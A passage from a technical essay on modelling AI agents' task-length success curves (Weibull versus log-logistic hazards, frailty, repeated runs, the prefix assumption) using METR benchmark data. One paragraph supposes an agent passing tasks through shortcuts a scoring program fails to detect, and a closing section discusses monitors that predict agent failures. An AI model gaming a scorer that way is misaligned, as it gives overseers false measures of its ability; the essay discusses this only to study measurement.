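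A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People succeeded on about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but the observed rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. Alternatively, the plot might pool people of different abilities. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the pooled curve would fall more slowly than an exponential.

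Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to the same kind of data in January and reran the analysis in February with newer models. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton took this to mean that agents don't accumulate errors as a task goes on and that "in fact they get better over time".

Ord accepted the result within days because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since, as he pointed out, a Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential. He gives a typical k of about 0.6 for AI agents.

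Hamilton also found no correlation between k and a model's size. The hazard fell by orders of magnitude from the oldest models to the newest, but its shape hardly changed. On this reading, scaling makes agents less likely to fail at every point in a task, but it doesn't make their risk decline as steeply as it seems to for humans.

The data may be too weak to support that conclusion. Hamilton warns that the two Weibull parameters are correlated and that weak models fail almost immediately, which leaves little information about the shape parameter, k. In its review, METR fitted each type of curve with one task family left out, then predicted the agent's results on that family. Log-logistic curves that all had the same slope gave the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian likewise found that a shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. If the agents' slopes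 are barely distinguishable in the data, a modest improvement in k from one generation to the next could easily go unnoticed.

### How much the shape matters

The table shows what different values of k imply for agents with the same 50% horizon. In the last column, that horizon is one hour.

| Shape k | Success at a tenth of the horizon | At twice the horizon | At four times the horizon | 99% horizon |
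|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 25% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| 0.9 | 92% | 27% | 9% | 33 seconds |
| 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 (human fit) | 74% | 41% | 31% | 0.04 seconds |

The curve is close to Ord's original exponential at the top of Hamilton's range for leading models. At the bottom of the range, on tasks a tenth as long as its horizon, an agent fails more than twice as often as the exponential predicts.

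The last entry for humans can't be right. It would mean that people with a one-hour horizon fail 1% of tasks that take 0.04 seconds, and nobody can do any task that quickly. More likely, some people fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, as METR saw when it timed them. The Weibull formula has no term for such failures, so they can be fitted only with a very high hazard at the start, which means a low k.

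The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard with a half-life of one hour, but 5% of its runs also fail regardless of the task's length, perhaps because it misreads the instructions. It would succeed on 94% of one-minute tasks and 47.5% of one-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has k = 0.60, which is Ord's typical value. If only 0.5% of runs failed this way, k would be 0.91.

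It is fair to call this a falling hazard because some of the risk comes right at the start, even though the agent doesn't get more reliable as it works. In its review, METR tested a log-logistic curve with success capped at 99.5%. The capped curve predicted results on held-out task families about as well as the uncapped one, so the benchmark data don't settle how large this constant share of failures is.

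### How firm is a k below 1?

Errors in the human times also make k too low. METR's review estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Agents will do better than expected on "eight-hour" tasks if some of them really take two hours, and worse than expected on "five-minute" tasks if some really take twenty minutes. Both errors make the success curve flatter than it would be with exact lengths.

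METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the lengths, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The Weibull horizons it reports for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.50 before the correction and 0.66 after. On the private tasks alone, the corrected value is about 0.74. METR warns against relying much on the correction, because adding as much noise as the data probably contain could leave the 50% horizon unchanged or raise it by 150%. Still, these reasonable choices move k for one agent across much of the range that Hamilton found for all the leading models, and none of them brings it to 1.

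Errors in the estimated task lengths would also matter if they grew with length. Kwa relays a point from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be systematically over- or underestimating how long they take. The effect on k is probably modest. If the estimates were right for one-minute tasks and rose smoothly to twice the true value for sixteen-hour tasks, k would come out about a tenth too low.

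A smooth curve may also be the wrong description. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and none at tasks of two to four. If the hazard were constant, a success rate of 60% would fall to 36% when the length doubles, and with k below 1 it would fall less. Success fell faster than either curve predicts, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

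Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve, which is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, predicted held-out results better than the log-logistic on all 12 of their measures. Neither a Weibull nor a log-logistic curve can flatten in the middle and then steepen again as much. A fitted k therefore averages over several orders of magnitude in task length, and it may not describe how the failure rate changes between, say, four and eight hours.

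Kwa reports that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success rate, although price should be a decent guide to the hours of work. A Weibull curve fitted against price would have a k near zero. This is probably because price is a poor guide to how hard a job is for the model, rather than because a model hardly ever fails after the first hundred dollars' worth of a job. METR's human times predict success far better than price does, but differences between tasks could still produce some or all of the apparent fall in the hazard.

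On METR's suite, the success rate probably falls more slowly with human completion time than a constant hazard implies. No correction tried so far has changed the direction of the effect, but its size is uncertain.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

It is also unclear whether the Weibull curve is better than METR's log-logistic. Hamilton compared them using a standard score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. Each curve scored better for seven models, and the log-logistic scored slightly better in a combined analysis of all the models. In METR's tests on held-out task families, the two did about equally well.

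The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree so closely because most of the data lie where success rates are between about 20% and 80%, and both curves have nearly the same shape there. They differ more at very high and very low success rates. Ord reports that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it is more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

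The gap is sometimes narrower. The horizons in METR's review imply that Opus 4.6 has a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds on the log-logistic curve and 8 seconds on the Weibull. Both are very short for a model that succeeds on half of twelve-hour tasks. They are extrapolations rather than measurements, and a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the curves they come from.

Kwa makes a similar point about the 80% horizon. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and the bottom of the success curve separately. An agent that gets better at the hardest tasks, and no worse at anything else, can end up with a lower 80% horizon. This may help explain a result that puzzled Ord. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one, so Ord expected its k to be unusually low, like the human value. Hamilton's estimate of k was similar to those for other agents. Ord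 suspects noise, since there is little data on any single model.

The choice of curve matters a lot when deciding what to delegate. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes if its hazard were constant, but only 84 seconds if k were 0.6. Even a very long 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to which tasks are safe to delegate when the work needs 99% reliability.

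Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take a far larger benchmark. Kwa estimates that METR would need around 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contains. Simple arithmetic supports a number of this size. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tasks if they are independent, so a perfect score would only just rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

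The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them had a broken scoring program or impossible instructions, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

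## Could differences between tasks create the fall on their own?

Pooling units that differ in risk can make a hazard appear to fall even when no single unit's hazard does. In 1963 Frank Proschan showed this with failure records for the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of Boeing 720 aircraft. Across the fleet, the failure rate seemed to drop as time passed since the last failure, as if the equipment improved with use. Each aircraft's records fitted a constant rate, but the rate differed between aircraft.

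In a 1979 study of human mortality, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard named such unobserved differences in risk *frailty*. Vaupel and Yashin gave another example in 1985. Fewer released prisoners reoffend in each successive year after release. This could happen because they reform, or because the people most likely to reoffend do so early and leave the group.

### How constant hazards pool into a falling one

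Suppose half the tasks in a suite are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01 per minute, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.10 per minute.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Pooled hazard per minute | Hard tasks' share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.055 | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.036 | 29% |
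| 30 minutes | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.016 | 6% |
| 60 minutes | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 0.010 | 0.4% |

If we follow a large group of runs over time, the pooled hazard starts at 0.055, the average of the hazards for easy and hard tasks. Runs on hard tasks fail sooner, so after 10 minutes they make up only 29% of the runs still going, and after an hour hardly any are left. By then, the pooled hazard has fallen to that of the easy tasks.

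When each task's hazard is constant, the pooled hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among the surviving runs. In the example, this is 0.045² at the start, or about 0.002 per minute. If the hazards of individual tasks rise, the pooled hazard changes at their average rate of increase minus this variance, so it can fall even while every task's hazard is rising.

In horizon data, the success rate at 60 minutes comes from a separate set of 60-minute tasks, including hard ones, and not from following runs over time as some drop out. The mathematics is still the same if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, because the success rate at length t is an average over tasks, here ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.10t). At 60 minutes the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so if the tasks were a minute longer, almost all the lost successes would be on easy ones.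 The agent would lose about 1% of its successes, which corresponds to a hazard of 0.01 per minute on a survival curve. A Weibull curve through the success rates at 10 and 60 minutes has a k of 0.58, close to the 0.6 that Ord considers typical of AI agents.

Ord raised this problem in a footnote to the essay that proposed a constant hazard. Ord wrote that some tasks are plausibly easier per minute than others, so a curve for the whole suite would average different exponentials and show a declining hazard even if each task had a constant one. The same caution applies to the Weibull fits that later changed Ord's mind.

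A pooled hazard can still be useful for prediction. A supervisor who doesn't know whether a task is easy or hard, but sees the run still on course after an hour, can infer that the task is probably easy and expect a lower risk of failure from then on. But the agent has not become more reliable, so a supervisor who knew from the start that the task was hard would have no reason to expect the risk to fall.

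### What a horizon curve can rule out

Zhao showed that METR's log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), is a mixture of constant hazards whenever the slope β is at most 1. The curve could therefore arise even if every task had a constant hazard and tasks differed only in how high it was. The same is true of a Weibull curve with k at most 1. These results follow from classical survival analysis.

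If a task has a constant hazard λ, its success rate at length t is e^(−λt). If λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate is 1/(1 + t/h), which is the curve for β = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a β of about 1 and a horizon of 59 minutes, so its curve is close to what this mixture would produce with an average hazard of 1.7% per minute. The easiest tenth of tasks would have hazards below 0.18% per minute, and the hardest tenth would have hazards above 3.9%.

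Zhao's other result allows hazards to change within a task. A task's cumulative hazard is Z(t/s)^k, where Z is the task's frailty and k is now the *within-task* shape. Z has the same distribution at every task length. A Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 can then come from any within-task shape of at least 0.6, but no lower. For the log-logistic curve, the within-task shape must likewise be at least β.

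The fitted shape is only a lower bound on the shape within tasks, because frailty can lower the fitted shape but never raise it. A fit of 0.6 rules out a hazard that falls more steeply within tasks than the fitted one does, but the hazard within tasks could still fall more gently, stay constant or rise. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53.

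If the hazard rose within each task, differences between tasks would have to be larger to produce the overall fall. With a Weibull shape of 1.2 within tasks, each task's hazard rises by 15% when the length doubles. One distribution of frailty turns this into a Weibull curve with a shape of exactly 0.6, whose hazard falls by 24% per doubling, but in that distribution the hardest tenth of tasks have at least 170 times the hazard of the easiest tenth. Mathematically, differences between tasks could hide any increase within them, but they would have to be extreme to hide a large one.

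Curves with β above 1 are more informative because their hazard rises at first, which no mixture of constant hazards can reproduce. In Zhao's model, the within-task hazard must therefore rise. A curve has a β above 1 if its 80% horizon is longer than a quarter of its 50% horizon. In METR's older data release, Zhao found a β above 1 for 15 of 32 models, including GPT-5 at 1.11. In the newer release, only one of 20 models had a β above 1, and the change of tasks was enough to lower GPT-5's to 0.79. Zhao gives no margins of error for these β values.

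All of this relies on the prefix assumption, which treats a long task as a short one that runs for longer. Without it, we can't use either a mixture or a lower bound to infer what happens as a run proceeds.

### How much do tasks of the same length differ?

The mixture explanation works only if tasks of equal length differ enough in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, measured this spread with a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty, centred on the average for its length. A task one standard deviation harder than average was about as hard for AI agents as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was about 23.

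A spread of this size could produce the whole fall in failure rate. If the hazard is constant within each task, a task with 4.7 times the hazard per minute is as hard as one that is 4.7 times as long. If the logarithm of the hazard is normally distributed across tasks, with one standard deviation corresponding to a factor of 4.7, the pooled curve at the 50% horizon has the slope of a Weibull curve with k = 0.59. A factor of 3 gives k = 0.72. Published fits for leading models mostly give k between 0.6 and 0.9.

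The factor of 4.7 is probably too high. In Moss's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on a randomly chosen task falls to 80% at a length of 0.8 minutes. On METR's own curve, which also pools all tasks of a given length, it falls to 80% at 15 minutes. In the comments on the post, a statistician who works with METR suggested that such gaps could arise because Moss treats tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated times alike, so errors in the estimates count as differences in difficulty.

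Evidence that doesn't depend on Moss's model also points to large differences. If length and luck alone decided the outcome, repeated runs by one agent on one task would often have mixed results. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that, in that case, about 60% of such sets of runs in METR's data would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. So something about the task other than its length, or about how it suits the particular agent, must matter a great deal.

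Differences between kinds of work can be larger still. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for its mostly software and research tasks. A suite that mixed the two would show a steeply falling hazard even if the hazard were constant within each kind.

### Errors in the human times

Errors in the recorded task lengths lower k the same way frailty does. If METR records a two-hour task as a one-hour task, the agent faces two hours of risk in one recorded hour, which doubles the hazard per recorded minute.

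These errors also explain part of the spread that Moss measured. If they are as large as those in METR's March 2026 review, they account for just under half of the spread (measured as variance on a log scale) among tasks with estimated times, but less than a tenth among tasks with three timings. The rest would be real differences in difficulty.

Most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. METR argues in its review that most of the longest recorded times are probably too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. Inflated times make agents look better on very long tasks than they are, which flattens the curve. As a rough test, METR capped every task's length at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

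Other errors push k up. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, and people who would have needed a long time are more likely to give up or fail. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), another version of METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues expect this to make recorded times too short, especially for long tasks, where the human success rate is often below 50%. Understating the length of the longest tasks compresses the upper end of the scale, so success seems to fall faster with length than it does.

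The recorded lengths of short tasks have a similar distortion. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25–75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead carries little risk for an agent, a short task contains less work that the agent could fail at than its recorded length implies, which again steepens the curve. Correcting these two biases would lower k further, so neither can explain a k below 1.

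### Which tasks reach the suite, and at what length

A broken task is an extreme case of frailty, because the agent can't succeed however short the task is. If 5% of the tasks at every length had faulty scoring programs, an agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of one hour would produce the same curve as the earlier agent that misreads 5% of its instructions. Its constant hazard would again look like a k of 0.60.

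The opposite fault also lowers k. Suppose the same agent can pass 5% of tasks by a shortcut that the scoring program doesn't detect. It would succeed on 5.4% of eight-hour tasks instead of 0.4%, and a Weibull curve through its results at one and eight hours would have a k of 0.73. This is one reason METR's checks for cheating matter for the shape of the curve as well as the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues say that at least one person has completed each METR task, which makes impossible tasks unlikely. But a check that removes tasks nobody could finish probably removes more long tasks than short ones, which raises the success rate on the remaining long tasks and lowers k. For the shortest tasks, METR wrote 71 and dropped the 5 that more than one person had failed. This probably raises agents' success on short tasks, and therefore k.

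Selecting tasks by how AI models perform on them would be more harmful. For example, an agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of one hour passes 89% of ten-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. If a benchmark's designers judged half of the ten-minute tasks it passes too easy and half of the four-hour tasks it fails too hard, and discarded both groups, the agent's success rates would become 80% and 12%. The fitted k would drop from 1 to 0.72. METR avoided this with its shortest tasks, which its staff wrote without seeing any AI results. Kwa and colleagues note that many other benchmarks favour tasks that current models fail.

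The calculations so far assume the same mix of tasks at every length. In the two-group example, half the tasks were hard at both 10 and 60 minutes, and k was 0.58. If half of the 10-minute tasks but nine tenths of the 60-minute tasks were hard, k would be 1.03 and the apparent fall would vanish. If only a quarter of the 60-minute tasks were hard, k would be 0.38.

METR's mix of tasks does change with task length. The shortest tasks are single questions that require no sustained work, such as which of four files is likely to contain a password. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 98% of these correctly but passed only 23% of the tasks in HCAST, most of which take people more than four minutes. Part of this drop comes from the switch from answering questions to acting as an agent, and that switch makes the curve steeper.

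Longer tasks also tended to be "messier" when Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench on 16 features of real work, such as a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose features partly because they expected them to trouble current models. Even so, messiness that increases with task length should raise k.

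RE-Bench, whose five problems raised Claude Opus 4.6's horizon so much, has the opposite effect. METR rates each problem at eight hours because that is how long it gave people to work on it. The problems reward optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good, so a handful of tasks can keep a model's measured success rate high on long tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, often a factor of two in each direction.

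### What the human curve measures

The human k of 0.37 seems to suggest that people's risk of failure falls much more steeply during a task than an AI agent's. METR relied on successful attempts only to estimate the lengths of tasks. The human success curve also counts failed attempts, so that reliance does not explain the difference.

Many of those failures, however, had little to do with the task. According to Kwa and colleagues, the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. They consider the resulting 50% horizon of about an hour and a half artificially low, since people could be paid for up to eight hours per task. Such early exits lower k, as broken tasks do.

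The human curve also pools people of differing skill, which Ord offered as a possible reason for its slow fall. If we again assume that every hazard is constant and that one standard deviation between tasks is a factor of 4.7, k is 0.59. If hazards also vary between people, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3, k drops to about 0.51. A lower k for humans than for AI agents is therefore expected even if nobody's risk falls during a task, so it is only weak evidence that people are better at correcting their mistakes.

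## What do repeated runs of the same task show?

An agent with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks might have an even chance on every task, or it might always pass half of them and always fail the rest. These cases look the same with one run per task. With two runs per task, the agent passes both runs on 25% of tasks in the first case and 50% in the second. Agreement between runs therefore measures frailty, the hidden difference in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Analysts can use this measurement to estimate how much of the fall in the pooled hazard frailty explains.

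### How often runs agree

Real agents fall between the two extremes. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of LLM agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, ran 12 models three times on each of 73 tasks. In 30.6% of the 876 combinations of model and task, the three runs included both a success and a failure. Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost the same overall success rate (58.9% and 59.4%), but Qwen passed all three runs on 50.7% of the tasks and Gemini on only 42.5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, both figures would have been about 20%. Success therefore depended heavily on the task for both models, and more so for Qwen.

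Chance still plays a part. When a failed run left out a required step, the same model often carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs of the task. This happened for 44% to 89% of the omitted steps, depending on the model.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between repeated runs with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. It is 1 if every run of a task ends the same way and 0 if the task makes no difference to the result. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across models, so no single correction for run-to-run luck would fit every agent.

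METR's repeated runs of the same task also agree much more often than they would if only task length and chance affected the outcome. Nguyen and Fithian treat this agreement mainly as redundancy, and their model gives less weight to tasks with many runs. Zhao uses it as evidence about the hazard rate.

### From agreement to the hazard

In Zhao's frailty model, one run of a task succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's frailty and k the within-task shape. If two runs of the task are independent, both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), because risks add on the cumulative scale. Making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/k) also doubles the cumulative hazard. A second run and a longer task therefore have the same effect on the chance of success, whatever the task's frailty. The same is true of the average over all tasks of length t:

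P(both runs succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

S is the success curve for single runs. If the hazard is constant within each task, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once. If the hazard rises during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than two hours, because the time after the first hour is riskier.

The table applies this to a log-logistic curve with a slope β of 0.8, at the 50% horizon. All three agents have the same success curve.

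| Within-task shape k | Equivalent length of a single task | Both runs succeed | Second run succeeds if the first did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 2.38 times as long | 33.3% | 67% |
| 1 (constant) | 2 times as long | 36.5% | 73% |
| 2 (rising) | 1.41 times as long | 43.1% | 86% |

More agreement between runs points to a rising hazard because the success curve is held fixed. With k = 2, tasks must differ enormously to produce a curve this shallow, so outcomes depend mostly on the task and repeated runs usually agree. With k = 0.8, much smaller differences are enough to produce the same curve, so outcomes depend more on luck.

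The equation also gives a test that doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. Suppose an agent passes 50% of one-hour tasks in a single run and 43.1% in both of two runs. On this curve, its single-run success rate falls to 43.1% at a task length of about 85 minutes. A task of that length has twice the cumulative hazard of a one-hour task but is only 41% longer, so the average hazard per minute must have risen. If the matching length were above two hours, the average hazard would have fallen.

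### What METR's runs show

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public releases of run-level data. The older release has 170 tasks and the newer one has 228, but 155 tasks appear in both, so the newer release is only partly a fresh test. The analysis covers 33 models in the older release and 20 in the newer one. Zhao repeated it with different weights and task selections.

The 95% interval for k did not lie entirely below 1 for any model in any of these versions. The repeated runs therefore provide no evidence of a falling within-task hazard. Zhao points out that failing to detect a fall does not show that there isn't one.

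Zhao defines frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Many of the intervals for these models lie entirely above 1, which, taken at face value, implies a rising hazard. The table shows how many.

| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
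| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks timed by human baselines | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6's success curve has a slope of about 0.6, which on its own suggests a steeply falling hazard. But its repeated runs agree so often that Zhao estimates k at 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. If k were 1.9, the hazard would rise by 87% each time the length doubled. The estimates also depend on the suite. GPT-5 has an estimated k of 3.7 in the older release and 2.2 in the newer one.

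The second row of the table addresses runs that agree because of a shared outside cause. Two runs launched together might both hit the same server fault, for example, and this agreement would look like frailty and inflate the estimate of k. Zhao therefore grouped runs into batches by starting time and compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, only five frontier models had enough of these pairs. The intervals for two of them, Claude 4 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6, now included 1, but their estimates of k were still about 1.5 and 1.8. The weaker result probably reflects the loss of data more than a change in the estimate. Zhao also tested directly for extra agreement within batches and found none in the pooled data, though the test would usually miss a moderate amount.

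The last row is more worrying because no frontier model in the newer release has an interval above 1 when only the tasks that people had timed are included. Across all the models in that release that Zhao could analyse, the median k is about 1.5 with every task included, 1.3 with only the timed tasks and 1.0 with only those whose times METR estimated, though fewer models had enough data for the last figure. Since both subsets give a lower value than the full set, some of the apparent rise may come from combining two kinds of tasks whose lengths METR measured differently. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible causes but cannot say which is responsible.

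Random errors in the human times would have the opposite effect, since they lower k here as they do in the ordinary fits. When Zhao corrected for them, the median k of frontier models in the newer release rose from 1.9 to 2.3. That correction is exploratory and would overcorrect if the errors were of a different kind.

Two other analyses of METR's data support the same conclusion. *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review for ICLR 2027 that Zhao describes, independently reached a closely related conclusion. It uses repeated runs to estimate the distribution of frailty without assuming a formula for it, and its corrected Weibull shapes are above 1. In some of Zhao's checks on simulated data, this estimator tended to overestimate k, so those shapes may be too high. Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao also reports, compared the task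 length at which an agent has an even chance of passing once with the length at which it has an even chance of passing four times in a row. The second was shorter by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 on average. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it shorter by a factor of 4, and the observed ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6. All three analyses use METR's runs, so any flaws in METR's tasks and human times affect them all.

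### Why final results can't reveal a failed prefix assumption

All of this measures how risk grows from shorter tasks to longer ones after frailty is removed. Even with repeated runs, interpreting it as what happens *during* a run requires the prefix assumption, that the opening of a long task is as hard as the same work would be as a separate task.

In a made-up example, an agent gets a 24-step calculation right 80% of the time. It gets a 48-step calculation that starts with the same 24 steps entirely right 40% of the time. At least three explanations fit these results.

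| Hazard within the 48-step run | First 24 steps right | Last 24 right, if the first were | All 48 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Constant | 63% | 63% | 40% |
| Falls | 50% | 80% | 40% |

The prefix assumption holds only in the first row, where the opening steps go equally well in both versions. In the other two rows, the agent does worse on those steps because they belong to a longer task. A benchmark that scores only final results records 80% and 40% in all three rows. Running each version a hundred times would make those percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show what share of long runs are still correct at step 24. An analyst who relies on the prefix assumption would fit a k of about 2 and report a rising hazard for all three rows.

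Zhao proves that whenever an agent's chance of completing a task falls as the task gets longer, no statistical method that uses only final results can determine whether the prefix assumption holds, however many runs there are. One survival curve always fits those chances, so we can imagine a set of tasks in which every shorter task is the beginning of a longer one. This imaginary set satisfies the prefix assumption and produces exactly the same final results as the real tasks.

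Final results can refute the prefix assumption in special cases. The simplest is when an agent passes a longer task more often than the shorter task it contains. Another case requires repeated runs. Suppose an agent always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never solves the others, but solves every 48-step task half the time. The average success rate is 50% at both lengths. Under the prefix assumption, extending a task cannot make it easier, so an unchanged average would mean that no task's success rate changed. But the share of tasks passed twice in a row drops from 50% to 25%, so some success rates must have changed. However, if longer tasks make their early steps harder, the success curve gets steeper and the final results still look consistent with the assumption.

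### The rival reading: longer tasks are harder throughout

A k above 1 may mean only that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs for the task. A four-hour task could be riskier per minute than a one-hour task from the start, perhaps because the agent has to absorb more instructions or work in a larger codebase. The hazard during the run could then be constant or even falling.

According to the anonymous paper, if difficulty grows as task length to the power g, results from tasks of different lengths measure k + g instead of the within-task shape, k. The estimate of 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore come from a k of 1.9 and no growth in difficulty, or equally from a k of 0.8, which means a falling hazard, and a g of 1.1. The paper assumes that g is zero and says that this assumption cannot be tested with data of this kind.

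*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a model can do worse on work it can otherwise do when that work is part of something longer. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's per-question accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when the prompt contained ten questions. Accuracy fell considerably more for some open models.

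The likely cause is that models reason less about each question when given more of them. Li and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens the open models spent per question fell roughly as a power of the number of questions, with a typical exponent of −0.54. At that rate, each of ten questions gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Models can still answer questions that need little reasoning, but they start to fail those that need a lot. The prompts were far below the models' length limits, so lack of room doesn't explain the loss.

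The size of the effect may be quite different for agents, since a software project is unlike a list of unrelated questions. But an agent that cut back its reasoning in the same way would do the first hour of a long project less carefully than a one-hour task. In Zhao's own experiments on generated calculations, models also made more mistakes on the same opening steps when the task was longer. These extra early errors make final results overstate k.

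METR's tasks also tend to get messier as they get longer, which is some independent evidence for the rival reading. So far, the repeated runs suggest that, for tasks of equal frailty, total risk grows faster than the time a human needs for several frontier models. They don't show that an agent is more likely to fail in its fourth hour than in its first.

### A checkpoint inside the task

To separate the two readings, a benchmark would have to record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint before the end. According to Zhao, the shorter and longer versions of a task must start with the same work, with the same correct results and scoring, and the designers must choose the checkpoint in advance.

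Suppose an agent's shorter task is to write a parser that passes a fixed set of tests, and its longer task is to write the same parser and then a program that uses it. If the parser passes the tests in 70% of both the short and the long runs, the prefix assumption holds at that checkpoint, at least on average. If it passes in 70% of the short runs but only 50% of the long ones, the longer task has made the same work harder, as the rival reading predicts.

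In the strongest version of the design, the agent attempts each task several times at both lengths. Comparing the two lengths within each task removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. If length makes no difference, the short version is as likely to do better as the long one on any given task, so an analyst can randomly flip the signs of the observed differences many times and count how often the average is as large as the real one. This test is valid even with few tasks. Running each task at only one length can also reveal a problem, but it would miss a case in which extra length helped on some tasks and hurt on others to the same extent.

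Two checkpoints within the long task can test whether the hazard rises, without any prefix assumption. If an agent's average hazard on a task doesn't rise, its chance of being on course after two hours must be at least the square of its chance after one. For example, an agent that is on course 80% of the time after an hour should still be on course at least 64% of the time after two. With many tasks, the right comparison is between the share of runs on course after two hours and the share of pairs of runs on the same task that are both on course after one. If the two-hour share is clearly smaller, risk accumulates faster in the second hour on at least some tasks. Squaring the overall one-hour average instead of using pairs would let differences in risk between tasks (frailty) distort the comparison.

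Such checkpoints are harder to place in agent tasks than in calculations. An agent may write the program first and the parser last, and it may repair a broken parser an hour later. A run can therefore fail a checkpoint and still succeed, so the benchmark would need to score the final result as well. METR's data can't currently support the comparison because each task appears at only one length.

### Can a monitor tell which run will fail?

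The distinction between tasks and runs has caused similar trouble in research on failure prediction, which aims to stop or correct an agent before it fails. Researchers usually score a predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor based only on the task could assign a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first and a 90% risk to every attempt at the second. Its AUROC would be 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within each task,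 because every run of the same task gets the same score.

The same happens with real benchmarks. In a collection of 80,036 runs by coding agents, a predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall but 0.5, which is chance, within a task. Published failure predictors often have overall AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, so this one matches them without any information about what the agent does during a run. In the two collections for which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the figure, over 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall score are between runs of different tasks, so how well a predictor distinguishes runs of the same task hardly affects the score.

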